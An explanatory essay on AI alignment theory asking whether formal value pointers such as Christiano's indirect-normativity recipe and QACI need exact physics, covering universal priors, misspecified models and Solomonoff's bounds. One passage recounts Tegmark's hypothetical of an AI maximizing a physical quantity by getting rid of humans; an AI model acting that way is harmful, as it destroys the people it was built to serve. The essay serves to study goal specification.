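# Do formal value pointers need exact physics or a correct fundamental world model?

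## What is a formal value pointer, and where does physics enter it?

A formal value pointer is a mathematical definition of an AI's goal that refers to what a particular person would say or decide, without listing that person's values. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. It is one version of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "indirect normativity", in which designers specify a process for deciding what is good instead of deciding it themselves.

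Mathematics has no built-in way to refer to a physical person, so such a definition has to connect its symbols to a brain or to a file on a computer. Brains and computers consist of particles whose laws nobody has fully worked out, which raises the worry that a pointer works only if somebody gets the physics exactly right.

### Why refer to a person at all

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, a page on an alignment reference site, gives the motive for formal value pointers. Suppose a utility function, a rule that scores every possible world, could describe your preferences. That function probably has no short specification, and even if it has one, you don't know it. So the page defines a world's score as how good the page's author would judge that world to be after an idealized process of reflection. You can write this definition without knowing what the judgement would be.

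In ordinary language, people often refer to things without knowing what they are. A reader's comment on *The formal goal is a pointer* (2024) points out that you can refer to "the contents of the box I see in front of me" when the box is closed and you have no idea what is inside. The post itself makes the bolder claim that a sufficiently capable AI will end up with an excellent model of human values whatever its goal, because people are part of the world it is modelling. On this view, the designer has to direct the AI to those values but doesn't need to know what they are.

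*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, an essay critical of the approach, compares a formal value pointer to the definition of a very large number. Let *n* be the number of primes below 2^(2^100). This one-line definition fixes *n* exactly, although nobody will ever count that high. Mathematicians can still estimate *n* using the prime number theorem, which implies that roughly one in every 9 × 10^29 numbers below the bound is prime. Similarly, a formal value pointer is supposed to fix an answer that nobody can calculate but that a clever enough reasoner can estimate.

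*Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change*, a strategy statement from an alignment research organization, calls for a formal goal, meaning one made entirely of mathematics, with no human words for the AI to interpret. This is because an AI's ontology, the kinds of things in which it describes the world, may change as it learns, and a goal that depends on the old categories may then break. Under the test the statement proposes, a goal is sound if a mathematical oracle with unlimited computing power would take desirable actions when given it. The remaining job is to build a limited AI that pursues the goal well enough. One commenter objected that the foundations of mathematics could shift inside an AI too. That is possible, but it seems a much smaller danger, because revising a theory of matter doesn't change mathematical facts such as the number of primes below a given bound.

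None of this guarantees a good choice of person. Another commenter, on *The formal goal is a pointer*, asked whether Mao Zedong had a pointer to the right values. The reply, given with 60% confidence, was that nearly everyone would converge on much the same values if they were rational enough. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* is less optimistic. It lists decisions that any such scheme leaves to its designers: whose brain to use, at what age, in what surroundings, and how long the person should reflect. Even perfect physics would not settle these decisions.

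### Programs, weights and bridge rules

The main proposals all use the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. It assigns a weight to every program in a fixed programming language where programs are strings of bits. A program of *L* bits gets the weight 2^-*L*, so each extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, and a 13-bit program gets 1/8,192, one eighth as much. If no complete program in the language is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1, and we can treat them as probabilities.

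You then remove every program whose output disagrees with the data and rescale the remaining weights. If only those two programs survive, the 10-bit one ends up with probability 8/9 and the 13-bit one with 1/9. No computer can carry out the whole procedure, but the definition is precise. The choice of language matters somewhat. A program written for one language will run in another if you put a translator in front of it, so its length in the two languages differs by at most the length of the translator. That is a fixed number of bits, but a 100-bit translator allows the weights to differ by a factor of 2^100.

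A prior's hypothesis class is the set of world models to which it gives nonzero weight. For the universal prior, that class includes every world model a program can compute. An author might choose a narrower class, but a model outside it starts with zero weight, and no amount of evidence can increase that weight.

A program that simulates a universe produces a physical state, such as a very long list of particle positions, but the data we have is a file or a transcript. To predict that data, a hypothesis also needs a bridge rule, which says how to read the data off the physical state. For example, *QACI*, a working note on data location, says that locating a piece of data requires knowing its place and time, and how it is written in the elementary particles of a hard drive or a memory chip. The bridge rule takes up additional bits, which count against the hypothesis. It can also be wrong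 when the physics is right. A hypothesis with flawless laws still gives the wrong data if its bridge rule points to the neighbouring file.

### Two routes to a person

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano took a behavioural approach in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He claimed that, to his knowledge, the goal he proposed was the first precisely specified one that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

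The recipe starts from a record of one person's inputs and their responses. The simplest program consistent with that record stands in for the person. The recipe then defines a hypothetical situation in which the program has favourable conditions for thought, including ample resources and a great deal of time (centuries, according to the summary in *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*). The utility function the program arrives at is the AI's goal. Nobody has to run any of this, since the recipe's purpose is to give "what this person would conclude" a precise mathematical definition.

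The recipe may well depend on physics even though it never mentions atoms or fields. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) points out that if a deterministic universe has a short description, then the best specification of a human's behaviour will consist essentially of that description. Listing the wiring of a brain directly takes an enormous number of bits. It may take fewer bits to state the laws of physics and the universe's starting conditions, then add a bridge rule that picks out one organism's inputs and outputs. If the physical version is shorter by even 20 bits, it outweighs the direct one by about a million to one. Christiano listed this as a hazard because the search was meant to yield information about the human alone and would instead return a description of the whole universe.

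QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual intervals, starts instead from the universe. *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* (Leake and Persson, 2023) describes its core as locating our world, and strings of bits on computers within it, among all possible computational universes. QACI relies on a blob, a string of bits so long that a copy is unlikely to appear anywhere else.

Before anyone launches the AI, a real person generates a large random file on a computer and looks at it. The file is noise, so nothing much follows. Had it contained a readable question, the person would have spent perhaps a week on it and saved an answer. To determine that answer, a mathematical procedure goes through hypotheses about the entire universe, each with a starting state and a rule for what happens next, and searches them for the random file. Where it finds the file, it replaces the noise with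 a question of the same length, computes what happens next in the altered world, and reads off the answer the person saves. This is a counterfactual query, meaning a question about what the person would have answered to an input they never received.

One week is a short time to decide the world's future, so the answer can call for further questions to the same person. In effect, the person passes notes to other copies of that week. Leake notes in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* that large networks of such calls also give some protection against accidents, such as a truck hitting the person during one of the weeks. The process ends when an answer contains mathematics for scoring the AI's possible actions, and the AI looks for an action that scores well.

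To help pick out the right universe, Leake and Persson add two very large collections of data, one from before the random file existed and one from after it but before the AI's launch. They expect to include a dump of Wikipedia, a copy of a language model, the AI's own code and an explanation of the plan. Simpler programs again get more weight, though the formula is slightly different. In their sketch, a program of length *L* that reaches the desired output after *n* steps contributes 1/(2^*L* × (*n* + 1))^2 before rescaling. Longer running times therefore lower a program's weight, and each extra bit divides it by four, so at equal running times a 10-bit program gets 64 times the weight of a 13-bit one.

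QACI's formulas deliberately mention only data. The person is whatever physical process turns the question into the answer. In the discussion below Orthogonal's statement of strategy, someone working on the scheme argued that even a goal like "make as many diamonds as possible" would be harder to define than QACI, because the definition of a diamond would have to hold even if the physics changed. They added that pointing to pure information seems "more physics independent". This approach removes the need to define a diamond or a human being, but QACI still has to find the information in some physical world.

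### What "it needs exact physics" can mean

The claim that a formal value pointer needs exact physics could mean at least three things. Whoever writes the definition may have to include the true laws of physics in it. The hypothesis class may have to contain those laws, whether or not the person writing the definition could recognize them. Or the AI may have to know the laws, or calculate with them, before it can act on the goal.

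A definition can cover the true physics even if its writer doesn't know the law and her AI can't simulate the world. Leake's dialogue explains the search for data with the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that are each live or dead. A cell's next state depends on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are live. That makes 18 cases (two states, zero to eight live neighbours). A rule makes the next state live or dead in each case, so there are 2^18 = 262,144 possible rules, including Conway's. Suppose a woman lives in such a grid and doesn't know which rule governs it. She writes a definition that covers all 262,144 rules and every finite starting pattern: find the worlds that contain my file, replace the file with the question "What is your name?", and read the reply. The definition covers the true rule, although she never identified it. Her AI is a small patch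 of cells in the grid, so it can't compute the whole grid, but it can still guess that she would answer with her name.

Suppose instead that she carelessly leaves out every rule under which a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life. This removes half the rules, including Conway's. Even if the AI has since worked out Conway's rule perfectly, her definition still refers only to what the remaining 131,072 rules contain, which might include a passable copy of her. Or suppose she knows Conway's rule and writes it in explicitly. Then both the definition and the class have the physics exactly right, but the AI still can't compute the grid.

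In our own world, the claim about the author is the easiest to assess. Neither Christiano's recipe nor QACI contains an equation of physics. Leake describes the aim as pointing to the user "through" physics, "without having to decode physics ourselves", and Leake and Persson rely on a universal machine to include our laws among everything it can run. An author could choose to write out a specific physical theory and give the person's coordinates in it, and that pointer would depend on the author's physics, but the best-known proposals do not do this.

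Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the obstacles facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, note that such agents must rely on models that fit inside the environment being modelled. An agent inside the universe therefore cannot simulate it exactly. If acting on a formal value pointer required an exact simulation, no AI could do it. Leake answers that the AI makes reasonable guesses, as people do. Strictly, working out whether the boy in this room is thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle requires the history of the universe up to this room, but anyone who has met the boy can answer. Leake therefore separates the problem of making the mathematics point to the right person in the right world from the problem of building an AI that is good at finding solutions, and proposes to work on each while assuming that the other is solved. Whether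 an AI's guesses would be good enough is a fair question, but the answer does not change what the definition refers to.

The remaining part is the hypothesis class, and even Leake, QACI's inventor, does not claim to know how exact it must be. Leake asks "how precisely does the prior we're using need to capture our world" for a search to find the right copies of the blobs, and lists this problem, "physics embedding", among those the plan must solve or get around. It might be enough to search a generic program that runs every computation, or a quantum version of one if ordinary computers cannot simulate quantum physics efficiently. Or the definition might have to require that a world contain something like a dump of Wikipedia before it counts as ours, and then use the dump's location as a clue to where the blobs are.

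## Must the true laws of physics be among the hypotheses?

MetaEthical.AI, June Ku's attempt to write an ethical goal for an AI as computer code, avoids this question by assuming that the physics is already known. Ku supposes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. Given this model, the code searches for the decision algorithm that each brain implements, favouring candidates that have the same causal structure as the brain, compress its behaviour well and make its owner look as rational as possible. The code then works out what the algorithm's concepts refer to, and what the person would value if they lived up to their own standards for making decisions.

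Ku's code contains no laws of physics. The world model is a parameter, and the definition is only as accurate as the model supplied. Ku doesn't expect that model to be perfect. When a reader suggested inferring people's values from ordinary data about them, Ku agreed that a scaled-down system could use heuristics and approximations, but thought the AI should have an accurate concept of what it was approximating. This is reasonable, because new evidence can show that an AI's estimate of some fact about a brain is wrong, but it can't correct an estimate that is itself the goal.

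The same reader pointed out that perfect physics doesn't pick out a mind. A being who knew the position of every particle in your brain could predict which button you will press without mentioning what you want or believe. So even with the correct physics, a definition like Ku's still depends on its rule for finding beliefs and desires in the physics, and that rule could be wrong.

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) wanted the goal itself to be stated in terms of physics. Suppose an AI is told to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven, and it begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Once it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there are no souls, its goal becomes meaningless. Tegmark feared that "maximize the meaningfulness of human life" could become meaningless in the same way.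 On this argument, the only programmable goals sure to stay well defined are those expressed in physical quantities such as particle arrangements, energy or entropy. Quantum effects aside, a truly well-defined goal would specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time, but it is unclear whether time has an end.

Tegmark had no such goal to recommend. The candidates that looked definable included the fraction of all matter in the form of humans (or of *E. coli*) and the computing capacity of the universe. None looked desirable, and an AI trying to increase one of these quantities could probably increase it more by getting rid of us.

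The argument works well against souls, but physical quantities may not be as safe as Tegmark suggests. Describing something as an arrangement of particles relies on today's ontology, and a deeper theory might not include particles. A formal value pointer instead builds its goal from programs and strings of bits, which stay well defined whatever physicists discover. The hypothesis class then becomes the difficulty, because a string of bits has to appear in some hypothesized world before it can be used to identify a person.

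### A machine that runs every law

QACI, the scheme that finds a person through a file on their computer, also has a variable for physics, but nobody has to specify its value because the formula sums over all the possibilities. Leake and Persson begin with a set of world-states, each a snapshot of an entire universe at one moment. The set is countable, meaning its members could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. They then put a weight on each possible initial state, α. This state also contains the instructions for computing what comes next, so α specifies both the laws of physics and the starting conditions. For any state in the universe that begins at α, a successor distribution spreads weight over the states that come later. Counted from α itself, these weights must add up to 1.

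Leake and Persson sketch a universal quantum Turing machine as an example. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with an unlimited tape of 0s and 1s, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of internal states. A world-state here consists of the tape's contents, the internal state and the head's position. The quantum version can be in many such configurations at once, each with an amplitude whose squared size serves as its weight. A "time step" operator turns one combination of configurations into the next. When α describes a quantum universe, they expect the configurations to correspond to the branches of the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens somewhere.

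The weight of an initial state depends on its tape, read as a binary number *N* in which a 1 in cell *k* contributes 2^*k*. The weight is proportional to 1/(*N* + 1)^2, and the constant that makes the weights add up to 1 is 6/π², or about 0.61. A tape with 1s only in cells 0 and 3 encodes 9 and gets a weight of about 0.0061. Each extra cell in use divides the weight by roughly four, but no allowed starting tape has zero weight.

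Time gets the same treatment. Write *d*(*n*) for a weight proportional to 1/(*n* + 1)^2, and *s*(*n*, ω) for the squared amplitude of state ω after the machine has run for *n* steps from α. In Leake and Persson's formula, the weight of ω₂ as a successor of ω₁ is

*c* × the sum, over all *n*₁ and *n*₂, of *d*(*n*₁) × *d*(*n*₂) × *s*(*n*₁, ω₁) × *s*(*n*₁ + *n*₂, ω₂),

where *c* is the constant that makes the weights add up to 1 when ω₁ is α itself. The formula runs the machine from α until it reaches ω₁, then runs it from α again for longer until it reaches ω₂. It never starts a run at ω₁. A state can therefore count as "later" than ω₁ although it lies in a different branch of the same universe, which is looser than the everyday idea of one event leading to another.

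The sketch ends with its key claim, that because the machine is universal, at least one input tape implements any given quantum algorithm, "including the quantum algorithm implementing our physics". Nobody has to know which tape it is, but the claim assumes that our physics is a quantum algorithm. Computer scientists call the general form of this assumption the physical Church–Turing thesis. In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) says the thesis holds for a universe if a Turing machine can implement that universe's dynamics. Wolpert describes it as broadly accepted for our own universe but declines to assume it. QACI's claim similarly depends on a premise that most experts would grant but nobody has proved.

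The machine has to be quantum because the choice of computer affects how much weight the laws of physics get. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, so the hypothesis class contains the same laws either way, but most computer scientists believe that the ordinary computer sometimes needs exponentially more steps for the same job. Suppose a stretch of physics takes a quantum machine 100 steps and an ordinary one 2^100. Under QACI's time weighting, the state at the end gets about 6 × 10^-5 on the quantum machine and about 4 × 10^-61 on the ordinary one. Leake thinks that anything exponentially unlikely should count as not existing, and finds it strange that this should apply to a universe like ours merely because someone chose the wrong kind of computer. More generally, a hypothesis class can contain the true laws and still give them almost no weight.

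Known physics also uses real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, more than a Turing machine can process in one step. Leake's solution is to compute the universe repeatedly with increasing precision. The machine runs one time step with every number cut to one binary digit, then starts again and runs two steps with two digits, then three with three, and so on. For any event a finite time after the beginning, the computed version is indistinguishable from the real-valued one from some round onward.

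This works even for chaotic systems, because the error at any fixed time step eventually becomes small as the rounds get more precise. Suppose every error doubles at each time step, so that after ten steps it is about a thousand times larger. In the tenth round, the numbers start with errors of about a thousandth, and the prediction for step ten is worthless. By the fortieth round, the errors start at about one part in 10^12 and grow to only about a billionth by step ten.

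The starting conditions are a bigger problem. A comment on *solomonoff induction still works if the universe is uncomputable*, a later defence of the universal prior, notes that an exact starting point in classical physics can take an infinite amount of information to specify. If the digits follow no pattern, a finite tape can list only finitely many of them, and each one divides the hypothesis's weight by about four. In that case the true law would be in the class, but our exact world would appear only as a series of ever better approximations.

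Leake doesn't see this as a problem. When a character in the dialogue complains that the people in such a computation are only approximations of us, another replies that we might be the approximation and couldn't tell. That metaphysical claim is debatable, but a formal value pointer works either way if the person in the approximate world reads the same question and writes the same answer.

### Worlds that no program can compute

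A harder case is a universe whose laws no program can follow at any precision. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagined aliens who claim that our physics is uncomputable and offer to sell us black boxes that solve the halting problem, at one query an hour. Our best scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. Many people want to buy a box, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. It uses the universal prior, which gives such boxes zero probability, so it concludes that the sample was right every time by pure luck.

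Dai wrote that people would not reason like that, and that the universal prior therefore leaves out part of what we mean by learning from evidence. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai added that such an AI could never realize that its prior was wrong.

A more powerful machine doesn't solve the problem. You could base the prior on computers with a box that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs, but those computers have their own halting problem, which they cannot solve, and the new prior gives zero probability to any device that can. Dai had earlier suggested measuring simplicity by the length of a description in the language of set theory, which covers far more than programs can compute, but that prior still gives zero probability to a device that decides the truth of every set-theoretic statement. Leake considered adding halting-problem boxes to QACI's machine but left them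 out because ordinary computation is already enough to explain our universe. When asked what would happen to the mathematics if this whole picture were wrong, Leake's spokesperson in the dialogue says only that it would depend on how it was wrong.

Dai returned to the subject with a more general argument in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009). For any proposed prior, we can describe the smallest number to which it gives a probability below some extremely small bound. Because that description is short, a truly universal prior should give the number a reasonable probability, but by definition the proposed prior doesn't. This seems to imply that no prior can be fully universal.

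Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI alignment, answered that the universal prior is meant to match every computable way of making predictions, not to list every possible universe. A scientist who believes in the aliens' box is still computable, as far as we know, so some program in the mixture reasons just as that scientist does. If the scientist predicts well, that program gains weight.

A short calculation supports Yudkowsky. Suppose a prediction rule starts with weight *w* in the mixture. The mixture's probability for any sequence of data is a sum that includes *w* times the rule's probability, so it is at least that large. If each predictor is scored by the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the mixture's score can be at most log₂(1/*w*) bits below the rule's. For a 100-bit rule, which has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that is 100 bits in total, however long the data run.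 The bound holds even if no program could have produced the data.

Dai challenged this with an environment designed to defeat the universal predictor. Whenever the predictor guesses 0, the next symbol is 1, and vice versa. The predictor is always wrong, while the simple rule "always guess 0" is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky replied that the bound applies to the predictor's probabilities, not to its count of right and wrong guesses. He expected those probabilities to drift towards 50%, so that the predictor's total loss relative to someone who treats the sequence as coin tosses would stay finite. Dai accepted the bound for probabilities that a program can compute, but noted that people can also bet sensibly on probabilities they can define but not compute. On this account, the universal prior is an excellent predictor, but there is no general guarantee that it leads to good decisions.

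In the discussion of *solomonoff induction still works if the universe is uncomputable*, one commenter thought the universal prior would dismiss the box, since it would treat the box's record so far as a coincidence and give no reason to trust the next answer. Someone replied that a program can treat the box's output as random and still use it to predict other things. If two orbs both emit the same uncomputable sequence, the universal prior soon predicts that the second will repeat the first.

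The universal prior could also explain the box as a computer that runs any program it is given for some enormous number of steps and answers "never stops" if the program is still going. Nobody on Earth could catch this computer in a mistake, and a short program can describe it because some enormous numbers have short descriptions. The prior could therefore come to treat the box's answers as reliable for every practical purpose while being wrong about what the box is. QACI would give this explanation much less weight, because its weights fall as the number of steps grows.

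An uncomputable part of the world matters to a formal value pointer only if it affects the person. Suppose a woman has one of the aliens' boxes on her desk, and the rest of her world is ordinary. A hypothesis that replaces the box with a source of noise still contains her, and it gives the right answer to any question she can handle without the box. If she consults the box halfway through her week of thinking, the hypothesis may give a different answer from hers. If her neurons depend on an uncomputable process, no program matches her exactly, so the pointer can only use an imitation of her.

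### What belief settles on when every hypothesis is false

Realizability is the assumption that the true world is a member of the hypothesis class. Demski and Garrabrant agree that prediction doesn't require it, for the reason Yudkowsky gave, but they list several problems that can arise without it. Beliefs can swing back and forth forever. Events that a reasoner calls 80% likely may not happen 80% of the time. Its estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad, its estimates of hidden variables can also be poor, and it may fail to identify causes. They add that the existing proofs that AIXI, an idealized agent built on the universal prior, chooses good actions all assume realizability.

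The main concern for a formal value pointer is that it depends on hidden variables and causes. The data are files and transcripts, the person who produced them is a hidden variable, and a counterfactual query about that person depends on causes. The remaining guarantee covers only the data.

Unlike an agent inside the world, a definition on paper can cover worlds that nobody could ever compute. But it can still leave out the true laws of physics, either because they are uncomputable or because its author chose a narrow class of hypotheses. Some researchers respond by allowing hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

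Statisticians have studied what happens when the truth is not among the hypotheses since the 1960s. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) credits an early investigation to Berk in 1966. Statisticians usually expect belief to concentrate on the hypothesis with the smallest relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence) from the truth. Relative entropy measures how much worse the hypothesis scores than the truth, on average, for each observation. If the truth gives outcome *x* the probability *p*(*x*) and a hypothesis gives it *q*(*x*), the relative entropy is the sum over all outcomes of *p*(*x*) × ln(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)). With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Kleijn and van der Vaart, in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006), proved a version of the result for very large classes of hypotheses, under certain conditions.

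Take a fair coin and a reasoner who considers only two hypotheses, that heads has probability 0.4 and that it has probability 0.7. Both are false. Their relative entropies are

- for 0.4: ½ ln(0.5/0.4) + ½ ln(0.5/0.6) ≈ 0.020 nats per toss
- for 0.7: ½ ln(0.5/0.7) + ½ ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087 nats per toss

The 0.4 hypothesis gains about 0.067 nats on its rival with each toss. If the reasoner starts out undecided and sees 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of 0.4 are 794 to 1. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, they are about 10^29 to 1. The reasoner is now almost certain of a false hypothesis, and more tosses will make it more certain.

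If the 0.7 hypothesis were 20 bits shorter, a universal prior would initially make it about a million times more probable than the other, but about 208 tosses would typically erase that lead.

If the second hypothesis is 0.6 instead of 0.7, the two are equally far from the truth, and the reasoner never settles on either. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. A surplus of 100 heads is not unusual after 10,000 tosses, and it makes the odds about 4 × 10^17 to 1. But a fair coin eventually reverses any surplus, so the reasoner will switch forever between being almost certain of one hypothesis and almost certain of the other. This endless switching is the first item on Demski and Garrabrant's list.

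### When the nearest hypothesis is good enough

Whether a 0.4 chance of heads describes a fair coin well enough depends on the question. It correctly implies that the coin can land heads, but wrongly implies that tails is more likely. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, note that the nearest hypothesis is often of no interest in itself. But for some kinds of model, it is also the best available for a particular task. For example, if you fit straight lines to data and assume noise of a fixed size, the nearest line in relative entropy also has the smallest squared error.

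A formal value pointer needs a hypothesis in which the right file exists, the right person reads it, and the person responds as they really would. Errors elsewhere may be harmless. For example, a hypothesis that computes the universe to only a hundred binary digits is false, but this does no harm if the missing digits never affect what someone types during a week at a desk. So the true laws don't strictly have to be in the class, but some hypothesis has to be right about the person and end up with most of the weight.

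The second part is harder to ensure. The universal prior keeps only programs that reproduce the data perfectly, so an approximate law remains only if its program also includes a list of corrections. A participant in the discussion of *solomonoff induction still works if the universe is uncomputable* gave an example in which one law takes 100 bits more to state than another but comes 5% closer to the true values. The more accurate law needs about 0.07 fewer bits of correction per data point, so the two programs are equally long after about 1,400 points. With more data than that, the more accurate law has the shorter program.

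But a pointer needs a hypothesis that is accurate about one person, and the prior favors hypotheses that are accurate about the data as a whole. Suppose the data consists of a million encyclopedia entries and 20 answers from that person. Hypothesis A loses 0.001 nats on each entry and predicts the answers perfectly, for a total loss of 1,000 nats. Hypothesis B loses 0.0005 nats on each entry and 5 nats on each answer, for a total of 600. B beats A by a factor of more than 10^170, even though it predicts the person's answers badly. This couldn't happen in the long run if the truth were in the class, because a hypothesis that loses nothing on any of the data would beat both.

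These numbers are invented, but the situation is not far-fetched. Leake and Persson want their data to include a dump of Wikipedia, which would be vastly larger than any record of one person's answers. A designer who doubts the hypothesis class might prefer to add more data about the person, or about people in general. The theorems about relative entropy don't imply that a law accurate enough to account for Wikipedia must also get human beings right, though this is plausible, since human beings wrote it.

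### When updating goes wrong

Unlike in the cases so far, belief doesn't always concentrate on the nearest hypothesis. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* gives two examples showing that this requires extra conditions, even when the prior gives weight to the hypotheses around the nearest one. Grünwald and van Ommen found failures in fitting a curve to points, one of the most common tasks in statistics.

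Their simplest experiment generates each data point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, *x* is a random number between -1 and 1, and *y* is noise centered on zero. On tails, *x* and *y* are both zero. The best curve is the flat line *y* = 0. The hypotheses are polynomials of degree 0 to 50, and all of them assume the same amount of noise at every *x*. That assumption is false, because half the points have no noise. The hypotheses still include the flat line with an averaged noise level, which is the closest of them to the true distribution in relative entropy and has a substantial share of the prior.

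Grünwald and van Ommen expected a good learner to find the flat line. Instead, as data came in, standard Bayesian updating put most of its weight on more and more complicated curves, which were far from the truth and predicted badly. The easy points caused this failure. When the researchers trained the same method only on the noisy points, for which the model's assumption is correct, it did very well. In a related setup with a single large model, updating eventually recovered, but it needed far more data than a correct model would have.

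A weighted average of many wrong curves can give the data a higher probability than any single curve in the class, because the average has a shape that none of its members has. In this experiment, the mixture did very well by the logarithmic score, which Bayesian updating favors, even though its individual curves were poor. Yudkowsky's bound held throughout, so it guarantees little about the individual hypotheses.

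This matters for a pointer that depends on the contents of its hypotheses. QACI, for example, finds a person in each weighted world and combines the resulting scores for the AI's actions. If the mixture predicts well only because its members' errors cancel out, the people in those members may be inaccurate, and nothing ensures that errors in their answers will also cancel.

Grünwald and van Ommen propose a remedy called SafeBayes, which raises the probability of the data to a power η before updating and sets η from the data. With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and with η = 0 nothing is learned. In the polynomial experiment, SafeBayes set η to about 0.4 and predicted well, and it did hardly worse than the standard method when the model was correct. QACI's formulas have no such setting. Grünwald and van Ommen caution that they built their example to show what can happen, and that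 further study is needed to find out how often it happens with real data. Grünwald and Langford had already proved that Bayesian updating can fail like this, but in a more artificial problem.

A learner that acts on its beliefs has a further difficulty because its actions affect what it sees. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, extended Berk's result to this case and found that the nearest hypothesis depends on how often the learner has taken each action. One example they cite is a teacher who doesn't understand regression to the mean. Pupils who do unusually well tend to do worse next time, whatever anyone tells them. A teacher who praises good work and criticizes bad work therefore sees praise followed by decline and criticism followed by improvement, and years of experience may strengthen the mistaken belief that praise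 harms performance and criticism improves it.

In an example by the economist Nyarko, the learner keeps changing its action forever. Esponda and colleagues showed that the share of time spent on each action can still converge in such cases, though they also found examples where it does not.

QACI's definition avoids this trap. The observations it uses come from before the launch and its AI takes a single action, so the AI cannot change which hypothesis is closest to the data. Leake expects that action to be launching a better AI, which would presumably keep acting and learning from the results. A wrong world model could mislead that successor in the way Esponda and colleagues describe, but the data in the definition would not change.

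## Is it enough that a model predicts the person correctly?

If the hypothesis class contains a program that behaves exactly like the person, a theorem Solomonoff published in 1978 guarantees that the universal prior will eventually predict the person's recorded behaviour very well. But a formal value pointer also depends on behaviour that nobody has recorded.

### Solomonoff's theorem

Suppose a computable source, which may be partly random, produces an endless string of 0s and 1s. Let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities. Before each symbol, the universal predictor assigns a probability to a 0, and its squared error is the square of the difference between that probability and the true one. According to *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, the expected total of these squared errors is at most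 (ln 2 / 2) × *K*, or about 0.35*K*. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a bound about twice as large because it adds up the squared errors for both 0 and 1.

The theorem follows from the bound that Yudkowsky used against Dai. The mixture's total logarithmic score is at most *K* bits, or *K* ln 2 nats, worse than the source's. A probability that is off by *d* worsens the score by at least 2*d*² nats on average, so the squared errors can add up to at most half of *K* ln 2.

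If the source is deterministic, the predictor guesses wrong only when it gives the true symbol a probability of one half or less. Each wrong guess therefore uses up at least 0.25 of the 347, so the predictor can make at most about 1,400 wrong guesses, however long the string is. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the same bound, about 1.4 errors per bit of program.

A *K* of 1,000 is probably far too small for a person. If the shortest program takes a billion bits, the theorem allows a total squared error of 347 million. A transcript of 50,000 characters contains only about 400,000 bits to predict, so in that case the theorem doesn't limit the error in predicting it.

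Good predictions don't require the true laws. *Minimum Description Length Induction* gives the example of a string that alternates the digits of π with random digits. The predictor learns to give each possible random digit a probability of about 1/10 and the correct next digit of π a probability close to 1. Many formulas produce π, and a program makes the same predictions whichever one it uses. A program might likewise predict what a woman types from the laws of physics, from a model of her brain or from statistics about her writing.

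Christiano's recipe uses only the simplest program consistent with the record, whereas Solomonoff's theorem is about the whole weighted mixture. For typical data, this makes little difference to the predictions. But *Minimum Description Length Induction* also says, in a claim it describes as somewhat overstated, that choosing the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data can favour a simple false hypothesis over a complex true one.

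### Questions nobody asked

Suppose a woman has answered 10,000 everyday questions in writing. If asked to decide something that affects everybody, she would refuse to decide alone and ask to consult other people, but none of her answers show this. One program models her correctly. A second program is identical except that it leaves out this disposition, which makes it 20 bits shorter.

Both programs reproduce all 10,000 answers, but the shorter one has about a million times the weight of the longer one, or about a trillion times under QACI's weighting. If both are given the question of which of two plans should govern the world's future, the shorter program outputs a choice of plan, and the longer one outputs a request for other people's opinions. A definition that relies on the simplest program returns the wrong answer, and one that averages over both gives the right answer a weight of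 about one in a million.

Another million everyday exchanges wouldn't change this as long as both programs give each new answer the same probability, because updating then multiplies their weights by the same number and leaves the ratio unchanged. Solomonoff's theorem still holds, since it covers only errors along the string that actually occurs. If someone actually asked the woman about the two plans, her reply would count against the shorter program, but a counterfactual query never becomes part of the string.

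The answer to the most important question might also depend on which programming language the designer happened to choose, because a 20-bit difference is small enough for another reasonable language to reverse it.

The preference for short programs usually helps, though. A program that copies the woman until someone mentions the world's future, and then answers "purple", needs extra bits for the exception. The preference is dangerous when she has real dispositions that take extra bits to describe and never appear in the record.

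Similarly, an agent can learn the value of the policy it follows without its model of the environment converging to the truth, and without learning the value of other policies, as *Exploration Potential* (2016) points out. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme case, the "dogmatic prior", in which an agent starts out strongly believing that it will get zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. The agent never departs from the policy, so it never discovers that this belief is wrong.

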